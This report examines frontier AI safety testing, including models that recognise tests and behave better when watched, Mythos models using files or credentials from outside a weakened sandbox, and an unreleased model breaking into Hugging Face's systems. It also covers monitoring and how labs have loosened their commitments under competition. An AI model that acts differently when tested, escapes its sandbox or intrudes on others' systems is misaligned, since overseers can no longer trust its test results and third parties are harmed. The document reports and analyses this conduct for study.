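Harder tests are also slow to run. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 20 problems from its own research, each of which had delayed the company's work by at least a day. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts attempt biological tasks with the model's help, within about 16 hours. Graders estimated that the same work would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. A proper experiment would compare these teams with a control group working unaided, which would now need three working weeks to match their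 results. That comparison takes longer as models improve.

This may help explain why the Future of Life Institute found no such controlled trials with people for any of the nine flagship models it reviewed. Anthropic had run them for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. Another possible explanation, more favourable to the developers, is that a further trial changes little once a developer assumes that a model has crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic already gave Opus 4.7 the protections required at its threshold for known biological weapons, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its "High" level for biology.

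A developer that can't test a model fully can assume it has crossed a capability threshold and apply the stronger protections that threshold requires. This works well when the developer already has those protections. Anthropic used a version of this approach for Opus 4.6, preparing the sabotage report that its research threshold would require so that compliance wouldn't depend on a subjective judgement. The approach works less well at higher thresholds, where the protections may be very expensive or may not exist. A developer in that position has a strong incentive to find that its model hasn't crossed the threshold.

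### Models that recognise a test

A test of behaviour is useful only if the model acts the same way outside it. In September 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was being tested, or refused to continue for that reason, about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model generally behaved unusually well after noticing a test.

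Counting the model's remarks about being tested misses cases where it suspects a test but does not say so. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for patterns of activity inside the model linked to ideas such as fake or suspicious content, and found that these patterns had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed the patterns, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. This means that recognising tests accounted for some, but not all, of the apparent improvement.

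Test results can improve just because a model gets better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 4% of them. If the next version recognises 90%, they will see misbehaviour in 1%, although the model's conduct in the real world hasn't changed.

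According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated. The drop may partly reflect better behavior and partly reflect models recognizing the test, and the scores alone can't separate the two. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty and also uses monitoring during training, internal transcripts and outside tests.

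Checking whether a model recognizes that it is being tested adds work to each assessment, and the most informative check requires access to the model's internal activity. The most access OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported giving outside testers was a connection to a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Outside testers can't repeat Anthropic's suppression experiment with that access, so extra time would not help them much on this point.

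### When the model helps to test itself

The Opus 4.6 system card also contains the most direct admission of time pressure. Anthropic says its staff used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with harmful aims could in principle have interfered with the tests meant to detect them.

Anthropic thought the risk was small for Opus 4.6, since it had found no evidence of dangerous, consistent aims in the model. That argument is partly circular, because some of the evidence came from the evaluations in question. Anthropic's broader worry is that hurried staff will accept code changes they don't fully understand. Even a well-meaning model could then accidentally introduce a bug like the one that hid Heron's abilities.

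Refusing the help would also leave less time for testing. If the model does a week's debugging in a day, the testers gain four working days for tests they would otherwise have skipped. A sensible compromise would be to use an older, well-understood model for the work, or to have people check the parts of the software that determine the score.

### What testing costs

Few figures have been published, and the largest is for monitoring, which continues after testing ends. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a system that examines every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) a model processes and is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing required at roughly 20%. If monitoring uses the same chips as the work being monitored, a 50-day job takes 60 days.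 OpenAI made the system mandatory for reinforcement learning, a late phase of training, on its most capable models, and whenever its Astra model uses tools.

The announcement followed an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. He did not blame rushed tests, but the case shows how a wrong estimate of a model's abilities can lead to harm, because the estimate determined which protections were switched on.

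Figures for testing itself are smaller. Anthropic mentions using 1% of compute for elicitation as an example of the detail it removed from its policy in 2024. Its testing of Opus 4.7 for chemical and biological dangers included nine experts in biology and two in chemistry. OpenAI compares its models' answers on laboratory troubleshooting with those of 12 people with PhDs. Both companies also pay outsiders to find ways around their protections, up to $35,000 at Anthropic and $25,000 in OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5.

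These sums are tiny for companies that train frontier models. The real expense is probably delay, which none of the figures capture.

### Do those who test least also promise least?

The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison of nine companies. Seven experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and graded each company in up to six areas, and the index averages their grades. One area covers the testing companies did on their flagship models, and another covers the quality of their published safety frameworks.

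| Developer | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Testing | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | C+ | C |
| **Meta** | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| **Z.ai** | D | D- | F | D- |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | D- | F | D- |
| **xAI** | D | F | D- | D |
| **DeepSeek** | D | F | F | F |
| **Mistral** | not graded | F | F | F |

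The Institute gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in its table but C+ in its text, so the grade's apparent fall since December may not be real.

Companies that test less have weaker frameworks. Converting the letter grades into the index's grade points gives a correlation of about 0.95 between testing and frameworks, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But most of that correlation comes from the gap between the three leaders and the companies near the bottom. The three leaders all have the same grade for testing, while their grades for frameworks range from B- to C.

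The grades also share sources of error. The same panel judged both areas, so a reviewer who admires a company's framework may grade its tests generously. Both grades depend on what companies disclose, and the Institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return its survey. The Institute also has views of its own, and one of its 37 indicators rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

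Even a perfect comparison of nine companies could not show whether having a framework leads a company to test. A company that already tests might find a framework easy to write, or being near the frontier could lead to both, since leading companies attract more scrutiny and have more dangerous models to examine.

The answer also depends on what counts as a promise. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Two years later neither had published a framework, and the Institute found no account of tests for dangerous abilities in the material on their flagship models. They had promised more than DeepSeek, but all three got an F for testing. The Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause, so the leaders' good grades don't mean that their promises are getting firmer.

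### Too few testers, or too little interest?

Weak testing may be a choice about priorities more than a shortage of capacity, and xAI is the strongest example. It reported results for Grok 4.1 on existing tests of biology, hacking and deception, but none on the model's ability to automate AI research. RE-Bench, one of the best-known tests of that ability, is public, and Google DeepMind ran five of its seven tasks on Gemini. Running it on Grok would have taken some engineering time, but surely no more than xAI could spare. xAI also pays up to $20,000 for reports of serious security flaws, but its programme excludes problems with how its models behave.

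Z.ai published a score of 43.2% for its GLM-5 model on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software. It presented the score as a measure of ability, whereas Anthropic used the same test as evidence about how dangerous a model might be. Z.ai also told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

Meta's improvement also seems better explained by a change of priorities than by the supply of testers, who did not become plentiful in the six months between the two editions of the index. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk after a leadership reshuffle. For Muse Spark, Meta worked with eight outside organisations and concluded that the unprotected model posed a high chemical and biological risk, which its protections then reduced. Small changes in grade deserve some caution, because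 the panel gained a member and the index gained two indicators between editions.

The Chinese companies are harder to judge. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud published no results for the dangers that the index covers, but China has no binding national rule that requires tests for those dangers. It does require security assessments before many public releases, so a Chinese developer may assign its testers to the dangers its regulator checks, and little of that work would appear in the index. These companies are also behind the frontier, which makes light testing less dangerous than it would be at a leading company. Open releases add some risk back, because a developer can't recall published weights when a later test finds a problem.

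Lack of interest is a weaker explanation for gaps in testing at the leading companies. Anthropic has specialist teams, outside testers and a policy built around assessment, yet it still reported time pressure and tests that no longer worked. It could have released Opus 4.6 later, so priorities mattered too. But a few more weeks might not have produced a clear answer to questions such as whether a model can replace a researcher.

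One way to separate the two explanations is to offer developers qualified testers for free. A company that only lacked capacity should accept. The British and American government institutes already do something close to this by testing OpenAI's models without taking payment from the company. They may not have enough staff to test every developer's models, but a developer that turned them down could not easily blame a shortage of testers.

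## How have developers rewritten their commitments because of rivals?

A developer can change a safety commitment if it cannot keep it, or if it thinks keeping it would let a less careful competitor take the lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written provisions about rivals into their frameworks, and Anthropic's framework has changed the most. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its protections fell behind, almost regardless of what other companies did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its remaining promises to delay a model depend on how far ahead it is or how careful its competitors are.

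Most of these clauses rely on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. A model's absolute risk is all the harm it might do, and its marginal risk is what it adds to the risk that rivals' models already pose. Suppose three companies each offer an equally capable model with no safeguards against helping someone make a pathogen, and an attacker needs only one of them. If the chance of a catastrophe is 3% a year with one model, it is still 3% with three. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds no risk. Yet if all three withdrew their models, the risk would fall by 3 percentage points. Considering only marginal risk makes sense for a company that can't influence the others, but it gives a bad result when every company does it.

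### From an emergency exception to a general one

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) ruled out most arguments for weakening protections because of rivals. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required protections. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build a model but could not yet protect it as required. It could move a model to a lower level if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere, not counting information from other companies' language models. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if those models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

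The one narrow exception, which GovAI quotes, was that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". This could apply, for example, if a clearly bad actor was building more capable models so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weak filters would not have qualified as such an emergency.

In October 2024, the second version made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. The rival no longer had to be a bad actor, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. In return, Anthropic would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. The revision history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eleven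 notable changes for October 2024, and the wider exception is not among them.

The exception was easy to overlook because the main promise was still worded firmly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, opens with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safety measures. GovAI points out that all of the old policy's commitments were, in principle, conditional.

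The original idea for these commitments, which Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop in 2023, already included an exception based on rivals' behavior. Karnofsky later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) quotes METR's first proposal, which allowed a developer to continue if rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent that danger. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

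### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise, so the company no longer needed an exception to it. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit the company to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's old policy would eventually have required it to protect its more dangerous models from theft by hostile states. That standard, roughly Security Level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to make a detailed safety case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher.

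According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong future protections that it could lower if rivals did less. It now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

For example, suppose a rival releases a weakly protected model that can help novices make a known biological weapon, and Anthropic has a model of similar ability.

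| Policy | What Anthropic promised to do |
|---|---|
| **2023** | Keep its own protections, unless the situation amounts to an extreme emergency. |
| **October 2024 to February 2026** | Keep its own protections, but with the option of lowering them while it presses the US government to act. |
| **Since February 2026** | Keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, whatever the rival does. |

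The 2026 policy is firmer than the one it replaced for this danger, but weaker for dangers that need protections Anthropic hasn't built yet, including the most serious ones.

### When competitors can delay a model

Appendix A of the current policy contains Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments. It covers three situations.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must do | Can it delay a model? |
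|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear lead** | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will imminently develop one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. | Yes, until the argument is ready or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
| **Careful rivals** | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk. | Yes, until it has done so. |
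| **A better measure at a rival** | There is strong evidence that a competitor's protection is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. | Make a significant effort to match it. | Not necessarily. |

The table doesn't cover a close race in which one rival is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors will all have highly capable models within three months, but only one of the competitors can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic has no clear lead, and its rivals are not all careful, so it has no duty to delay. If the careless company fell a year behind, Anthropic would only have to consider the careful one, and would have a duty to match its standards. A single careless company near the frontier can therefore release Anthropic from both commitments to delay. In Armstrong's model, the leader also takes the fewest precautions when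 the race is close.

Uncertainty has the same effect. Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence before either duty to delay begins, and it has conceded that it will often lack enough information. A competitor can't show that it is careful without testing a good deal and disclosing some of the results. If a competitor can't test enough, Anthropic may be unable to tell whether that competitor is careful, even if the competitor's models are quite safe. A competitor's lack of testing capacity can therefore weaken Anthropic's promise to delay.

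Anthropic can always choose to pause. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that it made this explicit in version 3.1, in April, after readers asked for clearer wording. The current text adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the appendix. But nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this statement of intent. GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet the commitments it makes regardless of what rivals do.

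### A threshold met by expectation

Both commitments to delay apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic defines these by a threshold for automated AI research, and it has revised that threshold twice since February. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in mid-November.

The threshold would be met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also be met if the company observed or expected AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. If effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double speed.

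In July, Anthropic specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools doubled the speed of research but other factors slowed it by just as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and reasoned that a steady trend might simply continue. It admitted that the idea had been hard to turn into a usable definition.

Outside evaluators at METR then disagreed with Anthropic about how clearly the company was still below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's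 public report had said only that the factor was below 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended filing for its planned share sale. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

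The declaration's effect on these commitments is unclear. The clear-lead commitment covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the declaration may satisfy half of that condition. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which would be hard to find while OpenAI and Google are selling models of broadly similar ability. The careful-rivals commitment requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. Anthropic could therefore reach its threshold for automated research without having to delay anything under Appendix A. It has other plans for that point, including logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

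### Approval when others are already dangerous

Anthropic has added an internal check for cases where it wants to go ahead because rivals' models are already dangerous. Normally its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs its safety policy, approve each Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the company's directors. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if a major part of the decision to go ahead is marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose.

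If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies even partly on a marginal argument, it must also compare its models and protections with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment and describe the benefits of continuing. In that case, it must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

This check's weakness is that it starts with Anthropic's own conclusions. If the company finds that absolute risk is low, it doesn't need a marginal argument or the board's approval of one. In the three-company example, each company could use the procedure honestly and still decide to continue. The Trust's approval would help most if its members asked what would happen if every developer reasoned the same way.

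### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

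The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's score 3. OpenAI could in theory lower its own to 4 if it judged the added risk to be small. But two companies that both follow this rule can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each must stay above the other. Both would fall only in response to a third company that ignores the rule.

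OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix also differ in what happens when the company knows too little about its rivals. OpenAI needs evidence about a rival before it can loosen a requirement, so without that evidence the requirement stands. Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has evidence about its rivals, and can otherwise continue. This difference may matter more than the wording of any single condition, because companies usually know little about one another's safeguards. OpenAI would also need testing capacity to use its exception, since it would have to find out how well a competitor's protections work.

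After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, and it introduced continuous monitoring of its own training and models. The monitoring applies regardless of what rivals do, which makes OpenAI's overall commitments less dependent on competitors. It doesn't settle whether the adjustment clause will change, because a company can monitor its training closely and still relax its release requirements after a rival's careless launch.

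### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other companies account for competitors less explicitly. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommends its protections to the whole industry and says that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, uses the test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome and has no separate exception for rivals. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 sets some of its limits as test scores, for example that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions.

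| Developer | How rivals enter the 2025 text | Effect of a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Google DeepMind** | Its adoption of the protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. | Can weaken its commitments in general, with no conditions as detailed as OpenAI's. |
| **Meta** | The definition of a dangerous model depends on what is already possible without it. | Can keep Meta's model below the threshold, because the model no longer uniquely enables the harm. |
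| **xAI** | The numerical limits do not refer to rivals. | Does not change those limits, though xAI can revise them. |

Meta's approach is the least visible of the three. A company must decide to use an exception, and OpenAI would also have to announce it. Under Meta's definition, however, a rival's release could change the result of an assessment without anyone mentioning an exception. xAI's fixed scores avoid that problem, but their usefulness depends on the quality of the test.

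These 2025 texts may make Google DeepMind and Meta look more firmly committed than they are now. The Future of Life Institute found that both companies, among others, had weakened earlier pledges to pause.

### The case for the changes

Anthropic's central argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others trained and released models without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

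Karnofsky goes further and denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see another developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a reason to slow down too. This is one of the main points in the dispute. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms facing an intermediate risk may both hold back if each expects the other to, so a promise to pause could help by changing those expectations. If Karnofsky is right about even one strong competitor, Anthropic would lose its position by making the promise, and the race would not slow much. He declines to name the companies, so his claim is hard to check.

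Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible to meet in time. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026) cites RAND's view that the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capability thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build such protections that quickly without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it by a similar amount.

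Karnofsky argues that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but the pressure is most dangerous when tests are weak, because unclear results are easier to interpret in the company's favor.

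Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it strong evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but results were often unclear. It switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded controlled trial. He thinks a company that paused in this "grey zone" would probably seem to be crying wolf.

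He also argues that a promise motivates staff best when it is ambitious but achievable. He thinks that the old policy led Anthropic to make its models much more resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) for chemical and biological weapons, but that the more distant security goals were so daunting that staff did little focused work on them. The new roadmap therefore sets goals that staff think they can reach, and the main penalties for missing them are embarrassment and poor performance reviews.

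There is some early evidence that this can work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. It gave itself until January 2027 and was only moderately confident of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October, after the company compared an automated system with several months of bug bounties. This is one success, and Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself. Nobody knows whether it would have done the same work under the old policy.

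Karnofsky wanted to make the change early. He thought that waiting until a threshold was about to force a pause would send other companies a worse message, that they could abandon a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He doesn't believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI did pause some work in 2026, but briefly and after incidents of its own, whereas Karnofsky had a long pause in mind.

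### The case against them

Critics' first objection is that Anthropic broke its promise. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on Anthropic's earlier commitments, and that abandoning them makes it harder for AI companies to coordinate with each other and with governments in the future. thezvi still thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the commitments. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals did not follow. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

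The formal right to revise doesn't fully answer the complaint, because other people plan around a promise, and an exception in a footnote gives them little warning if the company's summary sounds unconditional. GovAI says that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pause commitment was binding. Any future agreement between developers would face the same problem, because rivals would want to know which promises Anthropic considers open to revision.

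The critics also think the new policy does too little to prevent a release after a dangerous finding. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's second post on the policy, calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". thezvi gives some weight to the regular Risk Reports, the roadmap and the points at which executives, the board or the Trust can block a decision. Beyond those, the reader has to trust Anthropic's judgment on three questions in which it has a financial interest: whether an argument for safety is strong, whether Anthropic has a significant lead and whether its rivals are careful.

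Even Karnofsky's argument about honesty can count against letting companies assess their own models. If the prospect of a pause can distort a company's assessment, removing the pause makes it easier to be honest, but having someone else do the assessment would also reduce the distortion. The current policy still places some burdens on a company that declares a model highly capable, so some of the pressure remains.

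Anthropic declared in November that it had met its research threshold, nine months after it removed most of the penalty for saying so. This is what one would expect if Karnofsky's argument is right. However, the declaration was in a document for investors, where leaving out a known risk can lead to legal liability. That may have encouraged candour as much as the new policy did.

Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he now wants the field to slow down. He also wrote that month that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would discover that it was wrong. Anthropic had tried to answer that question in its old policy with thresholds and required protections, though the tests could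 not always give a clear result.

GovAI also fears that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like its Risk Reports. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both made their commitments depend partly on rivals' actions by April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise. Version 3.0 is therefore unlikely to have prompted those earlier changes. Anthropic's wider exception of October 2024 came before both, but METR had been recommending this kind of flexibility since 2023, so the companies may have drawn on the same idea.

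Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI have mixed views on Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. They first reacted badly because they thought the change made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. A pause would also have been a credible warning that the danger was serious, and a Risk Report that describes a high risk and then defends going ahead would not have the same effect. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

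They compare three choices. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research near the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for rivals, which would have given it a reason to understate its marginal risk. The third choice was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer dropping the promise openly, but whether that does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

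They also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. A staffing commitment would be especially relevant to a testing shortfall. It would cost far less than a long pause, and outsiders could check it more easily than a judgement about the strength of a safety argument. They add that a company which believes only collective action can solve the problem should push harder for regulation.

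### Rivalry or a testing shortfall?

Companies have given different reasons for different revisions.

| Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic, October 2024:** six months between full assessments instead of three | Testing capacity. The shorter interval led to rushed work. |
| **Anthropic, October 2024:** wider exception for rivals | Rivalry, from the content of the clause. The list of notable changes gives no reason. |
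| **Google DeepMind, February 2025:** adoption may depend on other developers | Rivalry. Protections work for society only if all relevant developers have them. |
| **OpenAI, April 2025:** adjustment clause | Rivalry. A competitor's unsafe release could raise the background risk. |
| **Anthropic, February 2026:** promise to pause dropped | Mainly rivalry, along with unclear test results and slow government action. |
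| **Anthropic, July 2026:** research threshold revised | Difficulty in defining what to measure. |
| **OpenAI, August 2026:** rewrite announced | A model that the company had underestimated. |

Developers usually make a promise depend on other companies because of rivalry, while problems with testing more often lead them to change schedules and definitions. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite involved both. The company complained that the science of evaluation could not give decisive answers and that stronger models were available by the time its biological studies finished. These problems partly reflect a shortage of testing capacity, but hiring more testers would not have solved all of them.

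The timing also suggests that difficulty with testing contributed to the rewrite. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Competition doesn't explain why it had become so hard to judge whether models had crossed the old threshold. But Karnofsky had been pressing for a new policy for about a year, so the difficulty Anthropic reported in February can't have started the rewrite.

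## How does a shortage of testing capacity affect bargaining over safety?

A developer whose safety commitments depend on what its rivals do has a reason to negotiate with them, since each company could promise more if the others did the same. If one company is short of testing capacity, a common testing rule burdens it more than a rival with a large testing team, because its smaller team needs more weeks to do the same work. The company with the smaller team could refuse the rule, ask for more time or less demanding requirements, or accept the rule in return for help. Its best choice depends mostly on what each side would get without a deal.

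### Nash's bargaining solution

In economics, a party's disagreement outcome is what it gets if talks fail. No company will sign a deal that leaves it worse off than its disagreement outcome, so a company that would do well without a deal can hold out for better terms.

Many deals may leave both parties better off than the disagreement outcome. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over that outcome. Suppose two companies can share a gain of 2. An equal split gives a product of 1 × 1 = 1, while a split of 1.5 and 0.5 gives 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the companies can pay each other freely, Nash's solution always splits the gain equally.

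*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists the four assumptions behind the rule. The parties leave no gain unused, and parties in identical positions get identical results. The units each party uses to measure its payoff don't affect the result. Removing a deal that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change their choice. An alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, drops the last assumption and shares the gains in proportion to the most each party could gain. Both solutions give the same answer in the example below.

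Both solutions describe a reasonable deal between parties who know each other's payoffs. Real negotiators may split the gain unevenly or fail to agree.

### An invented example

Two developers, A and B, are discussing a rule that would require both to run the same tests before a release. The tests would take A 3 weeks and B 12. Each week of delay costs the company that waits 1 unit of profit. Each company's testing is worth 4 units to each developer, because a serious accident with either model would bring lawsuits, lost customers and harsh new laws for both.

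A gains 4 from its own testing and gives up 3, so it tests regardless of what B does. B would gain 4 and give up 12, so it doesn't test. The disagreement outcome is therefore 1 for A and 4 for B. Without a deal, B does better than A despite having the weaker testing team, because it benefits from A's testing without doing any itself.

| Arrangement | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No deal, only A tests** | 1 | 4 | 5 |
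| **Both test in full** | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| **A tests in full, B does half** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **A spends 2 to cut B's testing to 4 weeks** | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| **The same, and A pays B another 1** | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **B can test in 3 weeks unaided** | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If B complied in full, it would end up at −4. It would need a payment of 8 to be as well off as before, but its compliance is worth only 4 to A, so no payment could make full compliance worthwhile for both.

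Halving B's duty doesn't solve the problem. Half the testing costs B 6 and is worth 2 to each company, so the total benefit of 4 is less than the cost. A lighter duty can work if it keeps the tests that matter most. For example, if 4 of the 12 weeks cover the worst dangers and are worth 3 to each company, they cost B 4 and bring a total benefit of 6. B would still be 1 worse off than if it refused, but A could pay B up to 3 without ending up worse off itself.

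A could also make B's testing faster. Suppose A spends 2 on lending B test software and experienced staff, which cuts B's testing time from 12 weeks to 4. Testing now costs B 4 and is worth 4 to it, so B does as well as it would without a deal, while A gets 3 instead of 1. To split this gain of 2 equally, A also pays B 1, which leaves A with 2 and B with 5.

If B later builds a team that can test in 3 weeks, it gains 4 from testing and loses 3, so it tests without a deal and each company gets 5. A rule that gives B more time can work if B builds its testing capacity in the meantime. If B still needs 12 weeks when the extra time runs out, it will refuse again.

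In the example with the 12-week B, suppose fiercer rivalry doubles the cost of delay to 2 a week, because customers leave for a third developer while they wait. Testing would then cost A 6 but be worth only 4 to it, so without a deal A would stop testing and both companies would get 0. The deal with help would no longer produce a gain, because A would lose 6 to delay and spend 2 on help, and B would lose 8 to delay, for a total cost of 16 against benefits of 16. A smaller deal, in which B pays A to test and does no testing itself, would still produce a gain.

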